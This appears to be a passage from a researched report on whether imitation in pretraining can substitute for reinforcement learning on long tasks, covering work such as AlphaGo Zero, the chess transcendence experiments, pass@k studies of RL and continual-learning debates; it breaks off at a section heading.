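| New combinations | It applies a billing technique from telephone companies to a shop, which nobody has done |
| New methods | It handles customers who switch plans in a way that no existing technique suggests |

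### The case for learning from experience

The best-known defence of the counterargument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people know. They also expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company focused on learning from experience.

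Silver and Sutton argue that a model that can't test its ideas against the world would only echo what people already believe. In their example, a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with data from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got from each of these explanations to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

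Go is the standard example of self-play surpassing imitation. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day.

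In Go, imitation alone reaches a limit that reinforcement learning can exceed. The result is weaker evidence that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Zero had a better network and a simpler search than AlphaGo, so its 100–0 win doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, and the network trained on human games had no self-play training afterwards. In StarCraft, as described earlier, agents trained without human data were far weaker.

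Searching for new methods is also unusually quick in Go, because a computer can simulate the rules exactly and every game has a winner. If each of AlphaGo Zero's games had been a 40-hour project, 4.9 million of them would have taken 196 million hours, or about 98,000 working years.

Silver and Sutton's more recent example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, did start from human work. It learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with software checking each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The combination of a human start and later practice succeeded, but the practice was extensive, with a thousand machine proofs for each human one.

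In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel put it to Sutton that imitation in pretraining gives a model a reasonable starting point, so that it gets some answers right and developers can then train it on experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that a language model learns what a person did in a situation, but nothing in that training makes one action better than another, and that without a goal there is no truth for the model to have prior knowledge about. He also thinks that researchers who start from human knowledge have always ended up losing to those who didn't, and he speculates that this is because they get locked into that approach.

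The Minecraft experiment is a fairly good answer to the first of these points. OpenAI's policy learned from video without a goal, yet when a goal was later introduced, reinforcement learning got much further starting from that policy than from a random network. Sutton's historical point is harder to dismiss, but it concerns which research programme wins over decades. Human data could save a great deal of computation now even if other methods eventually overtake it.

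Patel (2025) returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he tried to state Sutton's position at its strongest before replying to it. He argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, and that it obviously can help a model learn from real results afterwards. The comparison is neat, but Patel concedes something to Sutton by making it, because the "reward" for each token is for matching what a person wrote, whether or not it was a good idea.

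In the interview, Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called copying a small thing on top of trial and error. It may still matter for the cost of AI, since a learner that can copy the procedure doesn't have to repeat the generations of failed hunts behind it.

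### Fewer mistakes than the people it copies

If a model matched its data exactly, it couldn't outperform the best person in it, at least in a simple setting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for k experts who contribute equally in every situation. The best possible imitator gives action y in situation x the average of the probabilities the experts give it:

f(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

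If an imitator perfectly reproduces a group of experts with varying skill, its expected score is the group's average, which is lower than the best expert's score. The counterargument's first premise is therefore right on this point, and even generous to imitation.

Nobody has to use the model that way, however. When a model writes, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours its likeliest options. At temperature τ, the probability of an action becomes

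p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Suppose players in some chess position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise scatter over five bad moves, 12% each. At τ = 0.5 the model plays the best move 69% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 practically always. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. In their setting it is the only way to beat the best of them.

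Researchers tested whether imitation can exceed its demonstrations by training models on chess games from Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of game records, without seeing a board or being told the rules. The researchers capped the ratings of the players in each model's training data at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. At that rating, the model capped at 1,000 would have an expected score of more than 90% of the points against any player it had learned from.

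The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play sensibly for a while and then blunder. Different people blunder differently, so the vote removes the blunders.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the higher-rated games. Their explanation is that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but the mistakes that separate a 1,500 player from a 2,000 player are not random, and better players tend to make the same ones.

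*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much voting can improve on individual experts when their mistakes are independent. The study used a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand, and simulated experts who each had 20% of the facts right. A small language model trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The correct answer was usually the most common in the training data, because 20 experts agreed on it while the other 80 were scattered over different errors. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as inaccurate as the experts.

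The same procedure makes results worse when most people share a mistake, because it favors the most common choice. In the earlier example of customers who switch plans, only the rarest of the three designs, used by 10% of engineers, avoided the double charge. An exact imitator would choose that design 10% of the time. This falls to about 2% at τ = 0.5 and to zero at very low temperatures.

Voting is still a valuable way to exceed the demonstrations on long tasks, because a small fall in the error rate per step can multiply the length of task a model can finish. It also needs no reward and no extra training. But it may not work deep into a project. Most chess positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the model must be relying on votes from positions it treats as similar. The middle of a software project never repeats exactly either, and similarity is much harder to judge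 there than on a chessboard.

### Many specialists in one model

The proof that an exact imitator can't outperform the best expert it imitates assumes that every expert contributes equally on every subject. In practice, experts write more than others do about their own subjects, as lawyers do about law and cryptographers do about codes.

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of questions about codes, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text exactly gets

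0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

on both subjects, and beats both people with no change in temperature. If they wrote equal amounts about everything, the model would score 60% too. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts. On average over the test, the one who is better at a question must also be the one who writes more about it.

One experiment divided a set of fictional facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. In some runs, each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts. A model imitating these experts could still become highly accurate if there were enough of them and they mostly kept to what they knew.

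Real models already show this kind of superiority. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a leading model stores more knowledge than anyone could acquire in several lifetimes. Broad knowledge can also replace some trial and error. An engineer who knows no tax law might discover from the shop's first annual accounts that she had charged the wrong tax rate on subscriptions. A model that has learned from what accountants write could avoid the mistake from the start.

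### Putting together what nobody has shown together

The counterargument's second premise, that skills nobody has demonstrated are absent from the data, is literally true. But it doesn't follow that a model can't learn them, since the data can contain the parts of a skill without the whole.

Abreu and colleagues consider questions that take two facts to answer. For example, one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows who founded the town, but neither can say who founded the person's birthplace. They argue that a model will learn to combine the facts if it is biased toward simple solutions and if combining is simpler than memorising. Combining is often simpler. With 1,000 entities and 10 relations, there are 10,000 single facts but 100,000 two-step questions, and a model can answer all of the questions by storing the facts and one rule for combining them.

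Sutton denies that anything in gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, favours such a solution. He told Patel that it will find a way to fit the training examples, but if several ways fit, nothing steers it towards the one that works on new cases. Where models do generalise well, he said, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. The experiment by Prystawski and colleagues described earlier suggests that he overstates this, since ordinary next-token prediction was enough for their model to link variables that had never appeared together in training, provided the fragments overlapped in a useful way.

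These combinations involve two facts or a handful of links, and a long project needs far more. The engineer's billing technique from telephone companies would have to fit the shop's database, its payment provider and the law, and she would find out by trying whether it fit each of them as expected. Imitation can plausibly suggest the combination, but making it work may still take a good deal of testing.

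### What it takes to predict a person

Another objection to the first premise is that copying the distribution of human text exactly might require abilities that the people who wrote it lacked. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a list by picking the primes first and multiplying them. But a model has to factor each product to predict the primes, and no known method can do this for large numbers on an ordinary computer.

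Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A biologist who has run an experiment on yeast can report the results, but a model that has read only the paper's introduction and methods must work out what they were. People also spend hours revising a paragraph that a model has to predict one token at a time. Even human errors are hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a man so well that she makes his mistakes, though she needn't be as error-prone herself.

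The results section of a paper records what happened, so a model trained to predict it is trained to predict outcomes. This is a good answer to Sutton's complaint that language models predict only what people will say and not what will happen. It is a weaker answer to the argument that imitation can't exceed its demonstrations, because a network may never acquire an ability that would lower its training loss. For example, no language model learns to factor enormous numbers from a list of such numbers and their prime factors. It gives every plausible prime a tiny probability, and its loss on the factors stays high.

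Yudkowsky also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the post objected that predicting text well enough to pass for a person might be easier than being one, while predicting it perfectly would be far harder, so the comparison depends on how well the model has to predict. Most of them accepted the more modest claim that the pressure to improve doesn't stop at human level.

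In an early imitation experiment, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human raters judged many of the results to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and skill showed little improvement on anything the copied answers didn't cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner much faster than its abilities. Starting with a stronger pretrained model helped more than copying more answers.

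The 2023 result is not a general limit on imitation, because the student model in the distillation experiments described earlier became good at competition mathematics by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The order in which models learn things still matters, because style is present in every line of text, while a decision to abandon a research project may be visible in one document out of a million.

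Even when a model acquires more ability than its sources, imitation does not train it to use the extra ability. The model still performs at the level of the character it is imitating. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors after seeing errors in the record of their own earlier work, which looks like a case of this. Developers use reinforcement learning partly to change which character the model imitates (see *Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or strengthens existing ones*).

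### New methods

None of this shows that a model can find a new method by imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. Their models got rid of errors, whereas Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, with strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Sutton, who plays chess himself, was struck by how it gave up pieces for a better position even when the benefit came much later.

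The boundary between a new method and a new combination isn't sharp, since every AlphaZero game is a sequence of legal moves. In practice, they differ in how one finds out that the idea is good. An accountant's knowledge of sales tax has already been tested, but a program could not have learned from anyone's records that a certain sacrifice leads to an advantage 40 moves later, so it had to play the games.

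How much this weakens the case for pretraining depends on the third premise, that some long tasks need skills nobody has shown. Some surely do, but many need new results rather than new methods. The biologist's finding about her gene is new, but she gets it with strains, temperatures and antibodies that thousands of people have used before. A model that imitated her would run the experiments too. The same reply applies to Silver and Sutton's historical example, because the writings of 300 years ago would have given a model records of people doing experiments to imitate, as well as the mechanics of the time.

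A model that copies a biologist's experiments must also be able to learn from them, because a biologist learns new things throughout a two-year project and uses them as she works.

### Learning during the job

In the interview, Sutton appealed to what he calls the big world hypothesis. People become useful in a job by learning about their own small part of the world, such as what each client wants and how the company works. The world is too large for anyone to put all of that into a model in advance.

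Patel had made a similar complaint in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that users have to teach language models the way someone might teach the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next student, who then has to play Charlie Parker from the notes. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of correction, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Coding assistants that summarise their own work to save space sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work.

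Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people also learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could let models learn this way too, and that they are worse at it than people only in degree. They are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He also thought that performance on most useful tasks at the time was limited by something other than on-the-job learning, since agents often got confused.

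In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people. Learning changes a person's brain, but a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends. Suppose a developer trains a model on the moves of a program that is learning a game by trial and error. The program updates its parameters millions of times as it learns. After training, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates without changing its own parameters, using only the temporary activity in its network as it reads. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he doesn't think a real network can.

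Byrnes's test case is a model trained on text from which all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, has been removed. He predicts that if the model were given the best textbooks to read, it would still fail to answer questions that go beyond them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn depends on earlier concepts, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up this understanding each time it produces a token. A student could answer such questions after a few months of study, because by then the early chapters would be part of how she thinks. Reading her own finished notes on the first day would hardly have helped her.

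The main objection in the discussion was that a model can write down an insight, and when it reads the words back, its early layers start from that insight. Models that reason before answering get around their limited number of layers this way. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook, equally unintelligible to a network that doesn't know the subject. His opponent thought a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, but expected this to take inefficient reinforcement learning. On that view, notes might let language models overcome the limitation, but this wouldn't support the claim that imitation is enough.

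Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, so both sides are arguing from how networks are built. The test is also extreme because it asks for a whole field of new concepts. The engineer needed only new facts about one shop, such as how it stores orders and when it charges people, and could state them in concepts that any programmer has. Models are good at using such facts when they appear in the text the model is given. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that the field now treats continual learning largely as managing that text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and better retrieval will make this approach useful over 2026 and 2027, though some models will still treat any note they find as important, relevant or not. Byrnes's objection is strongest for work like founding a branch of mathematics, and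 perhaps for work on large, peculiar codebases whose parts all depend on one another.

Developers could also let the parameters change. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model acts as teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an expert's demonstration of the task, and the student learns to match the teacher without the demonstration. Byrnes wouldn't count a system that gathers data and updates itself as a refutation of his argument, because it would be learning through an update procedure that a programmer wrote, not by imitating people.

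He is right about that, but it matters less for the cost of long tasks than it might seem, because the method needs no score from the end of a project. If something like it worked during a week of work, the model could learn from a discovery on the day it was made. The technical obstacle is that new training overwrites old knowledge, which is what ruined the NetHack player described earlier. Researchers first saw this problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is no less inevitable in modern language models.

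## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or strengthens existing ones

Reinforcement learning can nearly triple a model's score on hard mathematics problems. If the model could already solve those problems occasionally and has only become more reliable, the skill came from pretraining, and the argument's fourth premise looks sound. If the model now solves problems it could never solve before, some of the skill came from trial and error, which pretraining did not replace.

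For short mathematics and programming problems of kinds common on the web, the evidence mostly suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at using skills they already have. But on tasks that combine familiar skills into longer chains, it has taught models to do things they almost never managed before, and long-horizon tasks seem more like these than like the short problems.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

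*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which measures success within k attempts. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), tested on six sets ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. The study also tested two programming models and one model that solves problems that include pictures. During reinforcement learning, a program supplied the reward by checking the final answer or running tests.

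The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The trend was much the same on programming and image-based tests. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

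A small example shows how the curves can cross. A model that solves a problem with probability p solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. Its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 48%. But the trained model can never solve more than eight problems, while the base model solves more than eight on average with 32 attempts per problem, and practically all ten with 128.

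The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved one that the base model had not and failed to solve four that the base model had.

Yue and colleagues also followed a Qwen model through training, on held-out problems from the Omni-MATH collection and on MATH500, an easier set:

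| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The losses at 256 attempts are much smaller than the gains at one attempt. They also depend on the algorithm, since three of the six tested matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. The evidence that reinforcement learning failed to widen the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range.

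The table also gives some evidence against the fourth premise, because it shows that strengthening an existing skill can take a lot of reinforcement learning. At 1,024 attempts per step, the model had made about 460,000 attempts by the end of training, but it still solved only 28% of the held-out problems on the first try. The base model could solve 69% of them with enough tries.

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had produced new solutions by measuring how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. It predicted them about as well as it predicted the most predictable of its own solutions. This fits their conclusion that training had only made existing solutions more frequent, but they checked just two problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model.

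Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in one comparison, where a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This favours learning from records, except that R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains at 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, using a method that adds a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. The new solutions may have come from the teacher there too.

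### Lucky guesses and short training

The earlier worry about lucky guesses applies to these results too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model produced one for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where lucky passes are rare.

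Luck doesn't explain the result, at least on these tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives similar evidence from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning corrected the model's answers to 29 school problems, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared successes question by question across several models and benchmarks, and found more questions that were solved only before training than questions that were solved only after it.

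Some of the improvement evidently comes from training the model to act like someone answering a question, rather than from better mathematics. A base model continues text in many styles, and Yue and colleagues note that without examples to follow, it often produces badly formatted or nonsensical answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, changes related to formatting came first, and about 86% of the total change in the network features that the researchers tracked occurred within the first 50 steps. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selects which of the many writers in the training data the model imitates.

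Another objection is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) made the best-known attempt to find out with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), and concluded that long training does expand what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point to ProRL's success on artificial reasoning tasks where the base models had serious limitations.

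*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the length of training could matter because early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may drop others, while prolonged training can make rarer solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a modest effect of this kind. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after the model seemed to have stopped improving, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, even when they ignored formatting.

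Training length can't be the whole explanation, though. Sun and colleagues' model mastered factory puzzles it could not solve before training, after roughly as many attempts as Yue and colleagues' model made. The two runs differed more in their tasks than in their length. Qwen could already solve most of the mathematics problems given enough attempts, so training had little room to widen the range of problems it could solve.

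### Combining skills the model already has

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that knows two functions can work out g(f(x)) when it has never seen them together. The model first learned, by next-token prediction, what each function in a set does to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a word and g doubles its last letter, then f turns "shop" into "pohs", and g turns that into "pohss".

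Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at them but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training problems included simple combinations, the model learned to combine functions in general, including new pairs and chains of more than two. It also transferred the skill to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same functions and also found large gains on unseen combinations, at several depths of nesting.

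Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. This finding is the hardest so far to reconcile with the argument about pretraining, because the model had a target at every token and still didn't learn a general skill that another copy learned from a reward for the final answer. Prediction can sometimes teach a model to combine what it knows, as it did for Prystawski and colleagues' model, though that model learned from fragments that overlapped in a convenient way.

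Yuan and colleagues also object to how others have used pass@k. They argue that the scores of trained and base models converge at large k only on tasks where the base model already does fairly well, so tests on those tasks can't reveal a new skill.

Models in other experiments also needed the component skills first, but the results differ on what else a model needs. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used questions that require combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught the combination only to models that had both skills. Models trained by direct imitation of the combined task answered over 90% of familiar kinds of question correctly, but failed on new combinations.

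*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, using problems that each needed only one of the two. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually couldn't combine them. These results seem compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, who had also failed to teach combination that way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training skills separately, and finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

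*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Models trained on these pairs with reinforcement learning did better on chains of three problems than models trained the same way on unjoined problems. Accuracy was 69% instead of 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% instead of 58% for one with 30 billion.

Researchers disagree about where the first combinations must come from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain algebra problems only if the model had earlier imitated solutions to two-part chains. One likely reason is that the practice problems had three to five parts, and a model that can't yet manage two would almost never earn a reward. Yuan and colleagues began with easier combinations.

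How hard a combination of skills is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, the number game described earlier. The models learned to solve larger puzzles than they had practised on, using arrangements of operations that were new to them. They learned balanced arrangements such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones, and continued to have trouble with expressions like a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are nested on the right.

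These results don't show models inventing new methods. After training, Sun and colleagues' models solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar simulation skills in new ways, up from almost none, but they still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* reports the same failure in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suspect that their combinations were easier than mathematical ones because programs can be merged piece by piece, while a proof may need a new idea to connect its parts.

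### How much prior exposure a skill needs

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning added a skill or strengthened one the model already had but rarely showed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the pretraining data themselves. They trained small models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems about places such as zoos and schools. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

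In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it raised the score for a single attempt but not for 128 attempts, whatever the model had practised on.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised the 128-attempt score on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42%.
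- Practice that was too easy or too hard did not reliably widen the model's range.

Another experiment used pretraining data from two settings and varied the share that came from the second. The first setting included problems of every length, but the second included only two-operation problems. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer solutions to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

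This helps the argument because human records would need to contain only simple examples from a field for reinforcement learning to build on. But the 1% figure may not carry over to larger models. If the number of tokens matters, the requirement is about 100 million, and many subjects have that much text on the web. If the share matters, a model trained on 10¹³ tokens would need 100 billion tokens on the biologist's kind of yeast work, which almost certainly don't exist. The experiment kept the total amount of data fixed, so it can't show which one matters.

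With exposure taken into account, most of the results fit together:

| Before reinforcement learning | Effect of reinforcement learning | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves the task in a modest number of attempts | More reliable, with little or no increase in range | Yue and colleagues; *The Invisible Leash*; Zhang and colleagues |
| It knows the parts and sometimes combines them | Solves longer or unfamiliar combinations | Yuan and colleagues; *Composition-RL*; Zhang and colleagues |
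| It lacks one of the parts | Little or no transfer | *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*; Zhang and colleagues |
| The task needs a different kind of solution | Almost no success | *OMEGA*; Sun and colleagues |

Training length mainly affects the cases in the second row, where successes are rare at first and take time to accumulate. For those in the first row, more training may even reduce variety to some extent.

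Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here meant further next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For those problems, using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best results on a single attempt. A larger share worked better for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered.

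### Tasks with many turns

Most of these experiments grade a single written answer. Agents that search, run code and react to the results may learn differently. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions such as what nationality a film's director is. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

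Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's abilities. This result is weak evidence, because chance alone would split six questions at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Another set of 100 questions, which needed two independent searches, also gave five gains and one loss. For the two sets combined, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 4%. With a single attempt at each director question, the trained agent answered 34% correctly and the base model 36%.

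Training the model to copy expert searches for the same 200 training questions reduced the number of director questions it could solve from 77 to 73, while reinforcement learning increased it to 81. The model trained by imitation tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model. But the researchers constructed the expert searches from annotations, so the comparison provides little evidence about imitating people who explore and change course.

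Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger differences on four tasks. These were crossing a grid of ice and holes, writing code over several rounds, calling software tools and querying databases. The scores below are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts at each problem:

| Task and maximum turns | All turns allowed: base, trained | A quarter of the turns: base, trained |
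|---|---|---|
| Ice grid, 70 | 61.6%, 72.4% | 30.3%, 28.7% |
| Coding, 10 | 48.3%, 59.0% | 34.0%, 29.2% |
| Tool calls, 24 | 26.4%, 30.2% | 3.0%, 2.5% |
| Databases, 10 | 33.5%, 46.0% | 23.1%, 23.1% |

The advantage disappeared when the agents had few turns. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations and graded their next action. The trained model did better in 47% of situations on the coding task and 43% on the ice task. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in about two-thirds of situations on each task. It also finished 38.5% of the coding attempts with an inserted mistake, compared with 22.9% for the other model.

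Reinforcement learning had taught these agents to recover from mistakes, a skill that cloned policies tend to lack and published text seldom records. This result counts against the third premise, because a base model that chose single steps at least as well did worse on the whole task. However, the models were small and the tasks lasted at most 70 turns, and a base model trained on more text about repairing mistakes might have needed less reinforcement learning.

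### Why pass@k can't settle the question for long tasks

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capabilities as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. By that definition, a language model can solve almost any problem whose solution fits in its output, because it gives every possible token a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they rely on their base models having succeeded within about a thousand attempts.

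A thousand attempts is a reasonable limit for a competition problem but not for a week of work. Suppose that the online shop project requires 50 correct decisions and that the base model gets each one right 66% of the time. It finishes the project with probability 0.66⁵⁰, or about one in a billion. If training raises the rate for each decision to 98%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Training has then only strengthened choices the model usually made anyway, but it has made feasible a project that the base model almost never finished.

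The success rate of 10⁻⁹ counts as an existing skill in theory, but it is too low to detect in practice. One success would take a billion attempts on average. At the earlier estimate of 27 million tokens per attempt, that is 2.7 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or 2,700 times as many as Ord assumes for GPT-4's pretraining. A pass@k test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly record no successes, so if the model succeeded after reinforcement learning, researchers would report a new skill.

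Zhu and colleagues measured the same effect in agents working at a computer's command line. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. Over complete successful attempts, the small differences in each turn's reasoning and actions added up, and the trained model gave its own attempts about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times the probability that the base model gave them. This ratio greatly overstates the difference in ability because it applies to one exact wording, and a successful attempt can be worded in countless ways. But it shows why a model can assign each step a reasonable probability and still practically never produce the whole sequence.

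Yue and colleagues' predictability check would miss this because it averages surprise over tokens, and a difference that looks negligible per token can still make a long answer extremely unlikely.

If a model succeeds at the full project only once in a billion attempts, reinforcement learning would have to start with shorter tasks. A model that gets 66% of decisions right will complete a sequence of five about 13% of the time. If practice on these short sequences raised its accuracy to 98%, and the improvement carried over to the full project, a developer would need few week-long episodes, or none. Zhang and colleagues' models did carry skills from tasks with 14 operations to tasks with 20. But Zhu and colleagues' agents improved most late in an attempt and after mistakes, and a five-decision task gives a model little practice in those situations.

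## How much computation pretraining was predicted to save

Forecasts of how much computation pretraining saves range from a factor of about 16 to a factor so large that long tasks add almost nothing to the computation needed for training. Neither figure comes from measurements of long tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, got 16 by applying a formula for how well networks transfer what they learn from English to computer code. His calculation leaves out some of the computation required, and including it eliminates the saving. Cotra's 2022 forecast gives weight to a far larger saving, which she assumed rather than derived.

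### From English to Python

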